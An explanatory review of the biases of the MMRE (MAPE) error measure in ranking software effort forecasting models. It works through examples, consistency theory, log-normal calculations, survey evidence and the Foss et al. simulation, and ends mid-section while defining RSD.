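# Does MMRE rank forecasting models validly? Theory, simulations and real data on the biases of error measures

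## What MMRE measures and what a valid ranking requires

The mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE) measures forecast accuracy by dividing each forecast's absolute error by the actual value and averaging the results. Software engineers use it to judge models that predict how much work a project will take. Most other fields that forecast quantities, such as retail sales or electricity demand, call the same formula the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). Because MMRE summarizes a model's errors in one number, researchers and planners also use it to choose between models. They try several on the same past cases and keep the one with the lowest MMRE.

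The second use is disputed. Foss and colleagues tested it in *A Simulation Study of the Model Evaluation Criterion MMRE* (2002) and concluded that the lowest MMRE does not identify the best model, and that 15 to 25 years of findings about software prediction models were therefore unreliable. Whether they were right depends on how the formula treats different kinds of error and on what "best" means for a forecast.

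### The basic measures on four projects

A point forecast is a single number that serves as the prediction of an uncertain quantity, such as 900 work-hours for a project. Write ŷ for the forecast and y for the actual value. The residual is y − ŷ, which is positive when the project took more work than forecast. The magnitude of relative error (MRE) of one case ignores the sign of the residual and divides its size by the actual value:

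MRE = |y − ŷ| / y

MMRE is the mean of the MREs over all cases, and MdMRE is their median. PRED(25) is the share of forecasts that fall within 25% of the actual value, so a higher figure is better. The mean absolute residual (MAR) is the mean of |y − ŷ| without division by the actual value, so it keeps the unit of the data, such as hours. Forecasters outside software engineering call it the mean absolute error (MAE).

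Take four invented projects and two models that forecast the work-hours for each.

| Project | Actual | Forecast, model A | MRE, model A | Forecast, model B | MRE, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking page | 200 | 400 | 100% | 140 | 30% |
| Payroll module | 500 | 600 | 20% | 400 | 20% |
| Web shop | 1,000 | 900 | 10% | 700 | 30% |
| Warehouse system | 2,000 | 1,200 | 40% | 1,000 | 50% |

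For model A the MMRE is (100 + 20 + 10 + 40) / 4 = 42.5%, or 0.425. The MdMRE is halfway between the two middle values, 20% and 40%. The absolute residuals are 200, 100, 100 and 800 hours, which average 300. The same steps for model B complete the comparison:

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMRE | 42.5% | 32.5% | B |
| MdMRE | 30% | 30% | tie |
| PRED(25) | 50% | 25% | A |
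| MAR | 300 hours | 365 hours | A |

This is a rank reversal, in which one error measure puts A first and another puts B first on the same data. It happens because the booking page, the smallest project, accounts for 100 of the 170 percentage points that go into A's MMRE, while the warehouse system accounts for 800 of the 1,200 hours that go into A's MAR. PRED(25) depends only on whether each forecast is within 25% of the actual value. Kitchenham, Pickard and colleagues (2001) point out in *What accuracy statistics really measure* that it therefore treats a model that misses by 26% the same as one that misses by 260%.

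Model B's forecasts are also too low on all four projects, yet it wins on MMRE, which generally favours low forecasts. Shepperd and MacDonell (2012), in *Evaluating prediction systems in software project estimation*, give a simple example of why. One project has a forecast of 100 and an actual value of 10, and another has a forecast of 10 and an actual value of 100. Both forecasts have an absolute residual of 90 and are wrong by a factor of ten. The MRE is 900% for the first and 90% for the second, only because MRE divides the residual by the actual value. A positive forecast that is too low always has an MRE under 100%, while the MRE of a forecast that is too high has no upper limit.

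Jørgensen (2007), in *A Critique of How We Measure and Interpret the Accuracy of Software*, illustrates the same asymmetry with a project estimated at 1,000 work-hours. If the project takes 3,000 hours, the MRE is 67%. If it takes 590, the MRE is 69%. Judged by MMRE, the estimate is more accurate when the project takes three times the estimated hours, and Jørgensen doubts that people in the trade would agree.

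### How MMRE became the standard in software effort estimation

Software effort estimation uses what a team knows early in a project to predict how much work the project will take. The most useful predictor is usually the project's size, which analysts often measure in function points, a unit Allan Albrecht of IBM introduced in 1979. Function points measure how much business functionality a system gives its users, and an analyst can count them from a specification before any code exists. A typical model is y = A·x^B, where x is the size, y is the effort, and the analyst fits A and B to past projects.

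Samuel Conte, Hubert Dunsmore and Vincent Shen brought MMRE and PRED(25) to this field in the mid-1980s, and their 1986 textbook is the usual citation. According to Kitchenham and colleagues, almost the whole software metrics community has relied on MMRE since then, and to a lesser extent on PRED(25). Jørgensen knew of no other community that uses the name MMRE, and he suspects that this separate terminology helped keep software engineers from reading the large forecasting literature on measuring accuracy.

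The measures came with two thresholds for a good model, an MMRE of at most 0.25 and a PRED(25) of at least 75%. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1998), in *An Assessment and Comparison of Common Software Cost Estimation Modeling Techniques*, recount that Conte and his co-authors tried three existing models on six data sets and got MMREs between 70% and 90%, far above the threshold. Their new model, COPMO, reached 21%, but they had calibrated it separately to each data set.

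Jørgensen looked for the evidence behind the thresholds (he gives the first as 0.2, where most others give 0.25). In the 1985 text by the same three people, he found no study or argument supporting the thresholds, only undocumented statements such as that "most researchers" had settled on the PRED criterion. He read the 1985 text but not the 1986 textbook, so he may have missed an argument there. But Kitchenham and colleagues, who cite the textbook, also call the values arbitrary and say the field holds to them "by custom".

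The two thresholds are not equally strict. Kitchenham and colleagues show that if the ratio of forecast to actual value follows a normal distribution around 1 with standard deviation s, the MMRE tends to s·√(2/π), or about 0.8s. An MMRE of 0.25 then corresponds to an s of about 0.31, and only about 57% of forecasts fall within 25% of the actual value. For 75% of them to do so, s has to fall to about 0.22, which corresponds to an MMRE of about 0.17. These figures are rough because the ratio cannot really be normal, since it never falls below zero and has a long upper tail, but they suggest that a model could comfortably meet the first threshold and miss the second.

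The four invented projects show that a single case can change whether a model passes the 0.25 test. Model A fails with an MMRE of 42.5%, but it would pass with 23.3% if the 200-hour booking page were left out.

Why did people like the measure so much? Myrtveit, Stensrud and Shepperd (2005), in *Reliability and Validity in Comparative Studies of Software Prediction Models*, collect four advantages that its users have claimed for it:

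- Researchers can compare results across data sets.
- It does not depend on units. An MMRE of 10% is 10% whether a company records effort in work-hours or work-months.
- It allows comparison across all types of model, for example between a regression formula and a machine-learning method.
- It does not depend on scale. An error of one person-month on a ten-month project and an error of ten person-months on a hundred-month project both give an MRE of 10%.

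Myrtveit and colleagues consider the second obviously true and the fourth apparently true, and they reject the other two based on simulations. MMRE is still attractive, because a MAR of 300 hours means little to a reader who does not know whether the projects took 500 hours or 50,000. Shepperd and MacDonell, who prefer MAR, concede that it is hard to interpret and does not carry over from one data set to another.

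### How common percentage errors are

The habit goes well beyond software. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2010) searched the 2008 volumes of twelve journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology for articles that summarised forecasting performance as an average error. His counts total 208 articles, of which 177 used the squared error, 51 the absolute error and only 17 the absolute percentage error. Thirteen of those 17 were in the two specialist forecasting journals, where they made up nearly a quarter of the relevant articles.

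Gneiting also brought together four surveys of companies and other organisations, which show a quite different pattern. In the oldest, by Carbone and Armstrong in 1982, 9% of respondents used the absolute percentage error, compared with 27% for the squared error. In the three later surveys the absolute percentage error came first, with 52% of respondents in 1995, 45% in 2006 and 44% in 2007. Gneiting attributes this to businesses mostly forecasting demand, sales and costs, none of which can be negative. The surveys were small and voluntary. Paul Goodwin notes in *Foresight* (2025), a journal for practising forecasters, that the 2006 survey received 86 replies to 480 questionnaires.

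Later figures are less clear. *More on forecasting benchmarks* (Gilliland, 2012) discusses a survey by the consultancy Demand Planning LLC in which 67% of respondents used MAPE or weighted MAPE. The weighted version, used by 52% of respondents, divides the sum of all absolute errors by the sum of all actual values, which makes it a rescaled MAR and a different measure from MMRE. For model A above, weighted MAPE is 1,200 / 3,700, or 32%, while ordinary MAPE is 42.5%. Gilliland therefore doubts that anyone can average such numbers across firms into an industry benchmark.

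In *Supply Chain Forecasting*, Weller and Crone (2012) surveyed 200 manufacturers. The average MAPE for single products was around 40%, but some reported errors were so high that Weller and Crone suspected firms had entered their accuracy instead of their error.

The most recent survey result is from 2018 and is second-hand. The software vendor Blue Yonder cites a Gartner survey in which MAPE was the most popular measure in sales and operations planning, but gives no percentage. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the discipline, calls MAPE "very popular in practice" and describes a rival, the mean absolute scaled error, as popular in academia. Among the studies covered by *Large Language Models for Forecasting and Anomaly Detection* (2024), eight use MAE and three use MAPE, all three alongside MAE. In the summer of 2026, *Beyond Forecast Accuracy* (Qu, 2026) was still arguing to demand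 planners that MAPE has value but is not enough by itself. MMRE, under the name MAPE, therefore remains in normal use in business, while academic researchers have mostly preferred other measures.

### Valid rankings and reliable rankings

MMRE's popularity matters more because studies that compare software effort estimation models disagree with one another. Shepperd and MacDonell cite a review of 20 studies that compared regression with estimation by analogy, a method that forecasts a project from the most similar past ones. Nine favoured analogy, seven favoured regression and four found no difference. In another review, of 15 studies that compared formal models with expert judgement, five favoured the models, five favoured the experts and five found no difference.

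Poor data or clumsy use of a method could explain some of this. Myrtveit and colleagues raise the possibility that the measuring procedure itself is unreliable or invalid. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. They compare the procedure to a rifle in a firm mount. The rifle is unreliable if its shots scatter widely around the target, and reliable but not valid if they all land close together but away from the centre.

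A ranking of two forecasting models is valid if the error measure puts the better model first on average, over many samples of cases. It is reliable if the measure puts the same model first again on a new sample. The four invented projects show how reliability can fail. Model B has the lower MMRE on all four together, but model A has the lower MMRE on the three larger projects alone, at 23.3% against 33.3% for model B. A researcher whose sample contained no very small project would therefore publish the opposite conclusion.

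Larger samples and pooled studies reduce scatter but not bias. If the procedure is biased, more data only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Myrtveit and colleagues therefore insist that researchers examine the procedure before they combine results in a meta-analysis.

Checking validity is harder because it requires knowing which model is better without relying on the measure being tested. Real projects rarely provide that knowledge. A researcher who has only the forecasts and the outcomes can compute MMRE, MAR and PRED(25) and see that they disagree, but cannot tell which one ranks the models correctly. In a simulation, the researcher writes the rule that generates the data and so knows beforehand which model is better. This is why so much of the evidence about MMRE comes from simulations.

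### What a forecast is supposed to state

"Better" can be ambiguous even when we know exactly how the data arise. Suppose someone knows how likely a project is to take any given number of hours, and has to report a single number. At least three choices are reasonable. The mean is the average over all possible outcomes, the median is the value that the project is as likely to exceed as to fall short of, and the mode is the most likely value. The three are equal in a symmetric distribution with one peak, such as the normal. They differ for software effort, whose distribution has a long right tail because a project cannot take less than zero hours but can take several times what anyone expected.

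The usual model for such quantities is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal distribution. Call the mean of those logarithms μ and their standard deviation σ. Then:

mode = e^(μ − σ²), median = e^μ, mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

The mode, median and mean always lie in that order, from lowest to highest, and they are further apart when σ is larger. Take a project with a median of 1,000 hours and a σ of 0.6, which means that about two times in three the outcome lies within a factor of 1.8 of the median, between roughly 550 and 1,820 hours. The mode is then 698 hours and the mean is 1,197. A forecaster who reports 698 and one who reports 1,197 may know the same things about the project and have made no mistake. The first has reported the most likely outcome and the second the average outcome, which is over 70% higher. The project has about a 73% chance of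 running over the first figure and a 38% chance of running over the second.

A forecast's target quantity is the feature of the distribution that the forecast is meant to state, and people who ask for forecasts seldom name it. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who complain that forecasters are asked for their "best prediction" with no definition of "best", so some may report a mean and others a median or a mode. Jørgensen found the same problem in software companies, where an "effort estimate" can mean the most likely effort, the median, the plan or the budget, and the person giving it sometimes doesn't know which.

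Formal models have the same problem. Least-squares regression estimates the mean, which the few very large projects in the data pull upwards. Median regression on the same projects estimates the median, which is lower when the data are skewed in this way. Jørgensen warns that one estimation model may appear to beat another only because the two estimate different quantities.

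## Which forecast each error measure rewards

MRE cannot exceed 1 for forecasts that are too low but has no limit for those that are too high, so even a very low forecast gets a moderate score. A forecast of zero, the lowest possible, always has an MRE of 1, so a planner who forecasts zero for every project gets an MMRE of 100%.

Serious forecasts can have a worse MMRE than a forecast of zero, which scores 100%. Suppose that someone has to give the same forecast for all four invented projects, which took 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 hours. Forecasting their mean, 925 hours, gives an MMRE of 127%. Forecasting 750 hours, halfway between the two middle values, gives 103%. The best single forecast is 200 hours, the smallest of the four values, with an MMRE of 57.5%. The smallest project has the most influence because an hour of error on it counts ten times as much as an hour of error on the largest.

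### Consistent error measures

To find out which forecast a measure rewards in general, imagine a forecaster who knows the whole probability distribution of the outcome and wants the best average score. With squared error the answer follows from one identity:

E(y − ŷ)² = variance of y + (mean of y − ŷ)²

Expected squared error is the variance of the outcome plus the squared distance between the forecast and the mean. The forecaster cannot change the variance, so the best forecast is the mean. With absolute error, raising the forecast by one hour increases the error by an hour if the outcome lies below the forecast and reduces it by an hour if the outcome lies above. Raising the forecast therefore reduces the expected error as long as the outcome is more likely to be above the forecast than below it, so the best forecast is the median.

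An error measure is consistent for a target quantity if a forecaster who truthfully reports that quantity can expect a score at least as good as any other forecast would get. Gneiting writes this as an inequality. Let S(ŷ, y) be the error measure and T(F) the target quantity of the distribution F. Then S is consistent for T if

E S(T(F), y) ≤ E S(ŷ, y)

for every forecast ŷ and every distribution F in the class under study. It is strictly consistent if no other forecast does equally well. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. Allan Murphy and Harald Daan introduced the term in 1985, and they stressed that a measure is only ever consistent for some named quantity, never consistent as such.

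Consistency gives "valid ranking" a precise meaning. When two models have the same information and are both meant to forecast the mean, a measure that is consistent for the mean cannot, on average, rank a model that misses the mean above one that hits it, but a measure that is consistent for a different quantity can.

### From MMRE to a weighted median

Write f(y) for the probability density of the outcome. The expected MRE of a forecast ŷ is

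E[MRE] = ∫ (|y − ŷ| / y) · f(y) dy = ∫ |y − ŷ| · (f(y) / y) dy

The second form is an ordinary absolute error, except that f(y)/y has taken the place of the density. It does not integrate to 1, but dividing it by the constant c = ∫ f(y)/y dy, which is the mean of 1/y, turns it into a proper density g(y) = f(y)/(c·y). Then

E[MRE] = c · ∫ |y − ŷ| · g(y) dy

The constant c does not depend on the forecast, so the forecast that minimises the expected MRE also minimises the expected absolute error for outcomes that follow g. That forecast is the median of g. Gneiting calls it the median of order −1 because each outcome y has weight y⁻¹.

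The same weights appear when an analyst fits a model to past data. De Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues (2016), in *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models*, prove that minimizing MAPE is equivalent to absolute-error regression with each case weighted by one divided by its actual value. In the four-project example, the 200-hour project has 59% of the total weight, so the weighted median is 200.

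The median of order −1 gives more weight to small outcomes and less to large ones, so it is never above the ordinary median for any distribution of a positive quantity, skewed or not. *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021) notes that it is "sometimes much lower".

Gneiting proves a more general rule. If a measure is consistent for some quantity, multiplying it by a weight that depends only on the actual value makes it consistent for the same quantity in the reweighted distribution. For example, squared percentage error is squared error with a weight of 1/y², so its best forecast is the mean of a distribution with density proportional to f(y)/y². For the log-normal distribution, this forecast is even lower than the best forecast under MMRE.

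The rule also applies to MMER, which divides the absolute error by the forecast, even though this makes the weight depend on the forecast. The error |y − ŷ|/ŷ equals y · |1/ŷ − 1/y|, which is an absolute error between reciprocals with a weight of y. The best forecast is the median of a distribution with density proportional to y·f(y), which gives large outcomes more weight than f(y) does. MMER therefore rewards forecasts above the median of f(y).

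According to *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018), people who use percentage errors seldom issue the forecast that would minimise them, because they rarely have the full distribution needed to compute it. Error measures influence forecasts mostly through the choice of model. A researcher who keeps the model with the lowest MMRE will tend to keep one that happens to forecast low, even without anyone lowering forecasts on purpose.

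### The log-normal case with numbers

For a log-normal outcome the best forecasts have simple formulas. Let u = ln y, which is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Dividing the density of y by y multiplies the density of u by e^(−u), and completing the square gives

exp(−(u − μ)² / 2σ²) · e^(−u) ∝ exp(−(u − (μ − σ²))² / 2σ²)

This is again a normal curve with the same σ, but its centre has moved down by σ². The median of y is m = e^μ, so the best forecast under MMRE is m·exp(−σ²). Multiplying by y instead moves the centre up by σ², which gives m·exp(σ²) for MMER. The table also includes the other measures and gives each best forecast for the project from the previous section, which has a median of 1,000 hours and a σ of 0.6.

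| Error measure | Best forecast | Hours | Relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMRE | m·exp(−σ²) | 698 | 0.58 |
| MAR | m | 1,000 | 0.84 |
| Squared log accuracy ratio | m | 1,000 | 0.84 |
| Squared error | m·exp(σ²/2) | 1,197 | 1.00 |
| MMER | m·exp(σ²) | 1,433 | 1.20 |

The log accuracy ratio, ln(ŷ/y), has the same magnitude whether the forecast is double or half the actual value. Its expected square is smallest when ln ŷ equals the mean of ln y. If y is log-normal, that forecast is the median of y.

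How much does a forecaster lose by reporting the "wrong" quantity? The expected MRE of a forecast m·exp(a) is

1 − 2Φ(a/σ) + exp(a + σ²/2) · [2Φ(a/σ + σ) − 1]

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Similar formulas hold for the other measures. Applied to the four forecasts in the table, they give these expected scores, with squared error shown as its square root so that it is in hours:

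| Forecast | MMRE | MAR | Root mean squared error | MMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 698 hours | 0.45 | 607 | 933 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.54 | 541 | 812 | 0.54 |
| 1,197 hours | 0.67 | 565 | 788 | 0.47 |
| 1,433 hours | 0.87 | 647 | 823 | 0.45 |

All four forecasts are based on perfect knowledge of the same distribution, and each has the lowest error on a different measure. The true mean has an MMRE of 0.67, compared with 0.45 for a forecast 42% lower. The choice matters less for MAR, which is only about 4% higher for the true mean than for the median.

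The size of the distortion depends on how uncertain the outcome is:

| σ | Best forecast under MMRE, relative to the mean | Its MMRE | MMRE of the true median | MMRE of the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 1.50 |

At a σ of 0.3, the bias hardly matters because the three forecasts are close together and have similar scores. MMRE should therefore do little harm where forecasts are usually within a third or so of the outcome, as they may be for a region's electricity demand. Above a σ of about 0.75, a forecast of zero has a lower expected MMRE than the true mean, and above about 0.93 it also beats the true median. The old threshold of 0.25 for a good model also looks odd, because no forecast of a log-normal outcome, however well informed, has an expected MMRE below that unless σ is below about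 0.32.

The forecasts compared so far used the same information, but a low forecast can also have a lower MMRE than one based on much better information. Suppose that model A's information narrows each project down to a σ of 0.6 and A forecasts the true mean, while model B's information leaves a σ of 0.95 and B forecasts its median of order −1. About two thirds of outcomes lie within a factor of 1.8 of A's median and within a factor of 2.6 of B's. B still has the lower MMRE, 0.66 against 0.67. On MAR, A is clearly better, with an average error of 47% of the mean effort against 77% for B.

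Dividing by the actual value also distorts the average signed error, (y − ŷ)/y, which should be near zero if the forecasts are neither too high nor too low, so it is not a reliable way to detect such a model. In *Measurement of Software Development Effort Estimation Bias*, Jørgensen simulated 10,000 runs of a log-normal project with a mean of 236 hours, a median of 209 and a mode of 162. The forecast with an average signed error of zero was about 185 hours, 22% below the mean. By this measure, a perfect forecast of the mean appeared 28% too high. Dividing by the forecast instead removes the problem for forecasts of the mean.

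### When zero is the best forecast

The derivation assumed that the mean of 1/y is finite. De Myttenaere and colleagues show that this depends on how quickly very small outcomes become improbable. If the chance of an outcome below ε is ε, as for a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean of 1/y is infinite. Every positive forecast then has an infinite expected MMRE, and the best forecast is zero, which scores 1. If the chance is ε², the expected MMRE is finite. In a real sample every MMRE is finite as long as no actual value is zero, but when the mean of 1/y is infinite, the sample MMRE depends almost wholly on the few smallest values. The asset prices that Gneiting simulated have an infinite mean of 1/y, which is why a forecaster who always gave the same tiny number could get the lowest MMRE.

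The MRE is undefined on days when a product does not sell. *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* uses a zero-adjusted version in which the error of a forecast ŷ is ŷ/(1 + ŷ) when nothing sells and the usual MRE otherwise. The best forecast under this measure is never above the median of order −1, and for slow-selling products it is often zero, so a shop that relied on it to order stock would order nothing.

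### The defence: MMRE scores the most likely effort

Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Liestøl (2022) partly defend MMRE in *When should we (not) use the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE)*, starting from the same mathematics. For a log-normal outcome, m·exp(−σ²) is exactly the mode. The 698 hours in the example are therefore 42% too low only if the forecaster was supposed to state the mean. If the forecaster was asked for the most likely effort, 698 hours is the right answer and gets the best MMRE score. They conclude that MMRE is a proper measure for estimates of the most likely effort, but not of the median or mean, provided that effort is approximately log-normal. They argue that this assumption is reasonable for many software projects, and show the result's relevance on real software development data.

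The mathematical part is sound. West (2020), in *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting*, had noted the same identity in work on commercial forecasting. MMRE is strictly consistent for the mode as long as the class of distributions contains only log-normal ones. This corrects the usual criticism, which often assumes that a good forecast is the mean or the median. Jørgensen also changed his mind. In 2019, he had written in *Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates* that the forecast MMRE rewards has no link to any intuitive or common meaning of an effort estimate.

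The defence depends on two conditions, one about the shape of the distribution and one about what estimators mean by their estimates. Researchers can test the first only indirectly with project data, because each project runs once. They have to infer the distribution of effort around a single estimate from many different projects.

### Other distributions

The mode and the median of order −1 coincide when effort is log-normal because the same symmetric curve determines both. Let h(u) be the density of u, the logarithm of effort. The density of effort is then h(u)·e^(−u), and this curve, plotted against u, also gives the weights that determine the best forecast under MMRE. The mode is where the curve peaks, and MMRE's best forecast is the point that divides the area under it in half. These points are the same if the curve is symmetric, as it is when h is normal, but a modest skew in the logarithms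 is enough to separate them.

Three other distributions with a mean of 1,000 hours show how far apart the forecasts can be. The gamma distribution is a common alternative for skewed positive quantities. With a shape parameter of 2, it has nearly the same relative spread as a log-normal with a σ of 0.64. The Pareto distribution starts abruptly at its most likely value and has a very long upper tail. The fourth row is a rescaled example from de Myttenaere and colleagues, where the outcome is 500, 1,000 or 1,500 hours with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%.

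| Distribution | Mode | Best forecast under MMRE | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal, σ = 0.6 | 583 | 583 | 835 |
| Gamma, shape 2 | 500 | 347 | 839 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 500 | 630 | 707 |
| Three values, symmetric | 1,000 | anything from 500 to 1,000 | 1,000 |

The forecast that minimises expected MMRE is 31% below the mode for the gamma distribution and 26% above it for the Pareto. The symmetric case is the strongest evidence against the defence. Its mean, median and mode are all 1,000 hours, so the target is clear, but a forecast of 500 hours has the same expected MMRE (0.4) as a forecast of 1,000 hours.

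The true mode can score close to the forecast with the lowest expected MMRE even when the two differ substantially in hours. In the gamma example, that best forecast has an expected MMRE of 0.69, compared with 0.74 for the true mode, 1.05 for the true median and 1.27 for the true mean. If the target is the mode, MMRE is therefore tolerable as an approximate measure for a distribution of this shape, although it still ranks a model that forecasts the mode accurately behind one whose forecasts are nearly a third lower.

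West points out that analysts who fit a normal model to log-transformed data also have to estimate σ, and that allowing for this uncertainty turns the log-normal forecast into a log-T distribution. The log-T can look almost identical to the log-normal, with a clear peak well above zero, but it puts slightly more probability on extremely small values, enough to make the mean of 1/y infinite. Every positive forecast then has an infinite expected error under MMRE. West suggests truncating the distribution to a sensible range, which is harmless for software projects because none takes close to zero hours.

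A natural measure for forecasts of the mode counts a forecast as a hit if it falls within a fixed distance of the outcome, such as 20 hours, and as a miss otherwise. Gneiting shows that the best forecast is then the midpoint of the most probable interval twice that wide, which approaches the mode as the distance shrinks. He did not know whether any measure is strictly consistent for the mode of distributions in general. Jørgensen's 2019 paper pairs estimates of the most likely effort with PRED(25) on similar grounds. But the distance PRED(25) allows grows with the project's actual effort, so the best forecast can be far from the mode. For the log-normal project with a median of 1,000 hours and a σ of 0.6, the forecast with the best expected PRED(25) is 968 hours, close to the median and far above the mode of 698.

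### Whether estimators and models state the mode

The second condition is that the estimates being compared, whether from people or models, are meant to state the most likely effort. In *Communication of software cost estimates*, Jørgensen tested this with 423 developers from fourteen companies in Romania, Ukraine and Poland. He paid them their ordinary fees to estimate four systems, then asked which of several descriptions best matched what they had meant by their estimates.

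| What the developer meant by the estimate | Share |
|---|---|
| Effort if almost no problems, or no major ones, occur | 37% |
| Most likely effort | 27% |
| Effort as likely to be too high as too low | 5% |
| Effort that the work is unlikely to exceed | 9% |
| Not sure, or something else | 22% |

Only about a quarter chose the meaning the defence requires. Answers also varied widely within companies. In the largest group, 166 developers from one firm, 31% meant the most likely effort and 35% meant effort without serious problems.

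In a second study in the same paper, Jørgensen used an indirect method. He asked 42 companies, mostly in Eastern Europe and India, to estimate the effort for two projects and the probability of exceeding each estimate. He took a probability of 61–80% as a sign that the company meant the most likely effort, which fits the log-normal example, where the project has a 73% chance of exceeding its mode. On this reading, 23% of the companies gave the most likely effort for the more complex project and 27% for the simpler one. No respondent in either study was going to build the systems, so they may estimate differently on live projects, but I find it fairly persuasive that two such different methods gave such similar shares.

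Asking explicitly for the most likely effort would help, though it may not be enough. In Jørgensen's 2019 paper, 28 software professionals received that instruction for thirty maintenance tasks. He acknowledges that some of them may have been trying to keep their errors small in hours or in percent, without thinking about a probability distribution. He scored them on PRED(25), MAR and a version of the log accuracy ratio, and only two of the 28 were among the best five, ties included, on all three. *Analyzing and interpreting software development cost estimation error* (Jørgensen, 2025) lists a mismatch between the measure and the type of estimate among the causes of apparent error that are unrelated to skill.

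Estimates of the mode also have a practical drawback. Jørgensen (2014) points out in *Fallacies and Biases when Adding Effort Estimates* that they cannot simply be added to estimate a project's total effort. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks, each log-normal with a median of 100 hours and a σ of 0.6. The most likely efforts sum to 698 hours, but the expected total is 1,197. Of the 44 software companies he surveyed, only two both clarified what their estimates meant and had a proper method for adding them. A company that picked its estimators by MMRE and then summed their estimates would be choosing the people whose totals are most likely to be too low.

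For formal models the defence is weaker still, because the way they work determines what they estimate, which is seldom the mode. Ordinary least-squares regression estimates the mean. Regression on the logarithm of effort, the usual way to fit y = A·x^B, estimates the median once the analyst converts the result back to hours, provided that the errors are log-normal. Estimation by analogy gives roughly the mean or the median of the similar projects, depending on which the analyst uses. Jørgensen's 2019 paper matches one variant, which copies the effort of the single closest past project, with the mode, but one past project is more like a random draw from the distribution than an estimate of its peak.

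These differences alone can make one model score better than another. At a σ of 0.6, a flawless regression on logarithms has an expected MMRE of 0.54 and a flawless ordinary regression 0.67, although neither uses more information about the projects than the other. Jørgensen warned of this in 2007, using regression and analogy as his example. He expected regression to give higher estimates and wrote that this might give it a slight advantage. But MRE penalizes higher estimates more, so on his own premises the advantage should go to analogy.

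## The 2003 simulation that tested MMRE against a known true model

The formulas above give a forecast's expected score over infinitely many projects, but a study of effort models may have only thirty. Tron Foss, Erik Stensrud, Barbara Kitchenham and Ingunn Myrtveit examined samples of that size in *A Simulation Study of the Model Evaluation Criterion MMRE* (*IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, 2003). They specified a true model, generated projects from it, and counted how often each error measure scored the true model better than a wrong one.

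### A lower line through the Finnish projects

A set of 38 real projects from Finnish companies shows how lowering every forecast can improve MMRE. According to Myrtveit and colleagues, the projects range from 65 to 1,814 function points and from 460 to 23,000 work-hours. Their regression on the logarithms gives

ln(effort) = 1.70 + 1.05 · ln(FP)

where FP is the size in function points. In hours this is effort = 5.47 · FP^1.05, so a 500-point project gets a forecast of about 3,730 hours.

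Lowering the intercept from 1.7 to 0.7 without changing the slope divides every forecast by e, or about 2.7, so the forecast for the 500-point project falls to about 1,370 hours. If the errors are log-normal, roughly nine projects in ten take longer than the lowered line predicts. The lowered line still has a better expected MMRE than the original line.

The residuals of the Finnish regression have a standard deviation of 0.79 on the log scale. With that value, the log-normal formulas give an expected MMRE of 0.78 for the fitted line and 0.61 for the lowered one. An intercept of about 1.08 would minimize the expected MMRE, at 0.57. The intercept could fall to about −0.09, which would cut every forecast to a sixth of its original size, before the expected MMRE was as high as the fitted line's.

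This example can't settle which line is better, because the fitted line is an estimate from 38 projects and nobody knows where the true line is. An expected score also doesn't show how often the lowered line would get the better score in a sample of realistic size.

### One true model and four wrong ones

For the simulation, the researchers took a different data set as their pattern, 81 projects from a Canadian software house that Jean-Marc Desharnais had collected in the 1980s. They described the population with the equation

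ln(effort) = 3.03 + 0.943 · ln(FP) + u

where u is a normal random term with a standard deviation σ of 0.6. It stands for everything that makes two projects of the same size take different amounts of work.

The mean of u is −σ²/2, or −0.18, which makes e^u average exactly 1. The "true model", e^3.03 · FP^0.943, therefore forecasts the mean effort for projects of each size. If u had a mean of zero, the same model would forecast the median.

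They drew 1,000 samples of 30 projects from this population. In each sample, they calculated the error measures for the true model and for four rivals, each with either a wrong intercept or a wrong slope. Then they counted the samples in which the true model had the better score. They fitted no models to the samples, so the counts depend only on the error measure and on which projects were drawn.

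Here is what the five models forecast for a project of 500 function points, with the scores that the log-normal formulas give for projects of that size:

| Model | Forecast in hours | Relative to the true mean | Expected MMRE | Expected MMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 7,260 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Intercept 2.50 | 4,270 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Slope 0.920 | 6,300 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
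| Slope 0.970 | 8,590 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Intercept 3.50 | 11,620 | 1.60 | 1.36 | 0.49 |

A wrong intercept changes every forecast by the same percentage, but a wrong slope causes a larger percentage error on large projects. The model with a slope of 0.920 is 10% too low at 100 function points and 15% too low at 1,000.

Two of the rival models happen to give forecasts very close to the ones that a biased measure favors. For this project, the forecast with the lowest expected MMRE is 4,230 hours, and the intercept-2.50 model gives 4,270. The forecast with the lowest expected MMER is 8,690 hours, and the slope-0.970 model gives 8,590.

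### The measures SD, RSD and LSD

Besides familiar measures, the study used three based on squared errors. Myrtveit and colleagues give their definitions. The standard deviation (SD) of a model's errors is

SD = √[ Σ(y − ŷ)² / (n − 1) ]

where n is the number of projects. Despite its name, it does not subtract the average error first, so a model that is always 1,000 hours too low gets a poor score even if its errors never vary. For practical purposes it is the root mean squared error, and the forecast that minimises it is the mean.

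A drawback of SD is that it gives large software projects more weight, because errors in hours grow with project size. In the simulated population, effort varies almost nine times as much for projects of 1,000 function points as for projects of 100. Since SD squares the errors, a typical large project counts about 77 times as much as a typical small one. In a sample of 30 projects, the ranking may then depend on the three or four largest.

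The relative standard deviation (RSD) divides each error by the project's size x in function points before squaring it:

RSD = √[ Σ((y − ŷ) / x)² / (n − 1) ]

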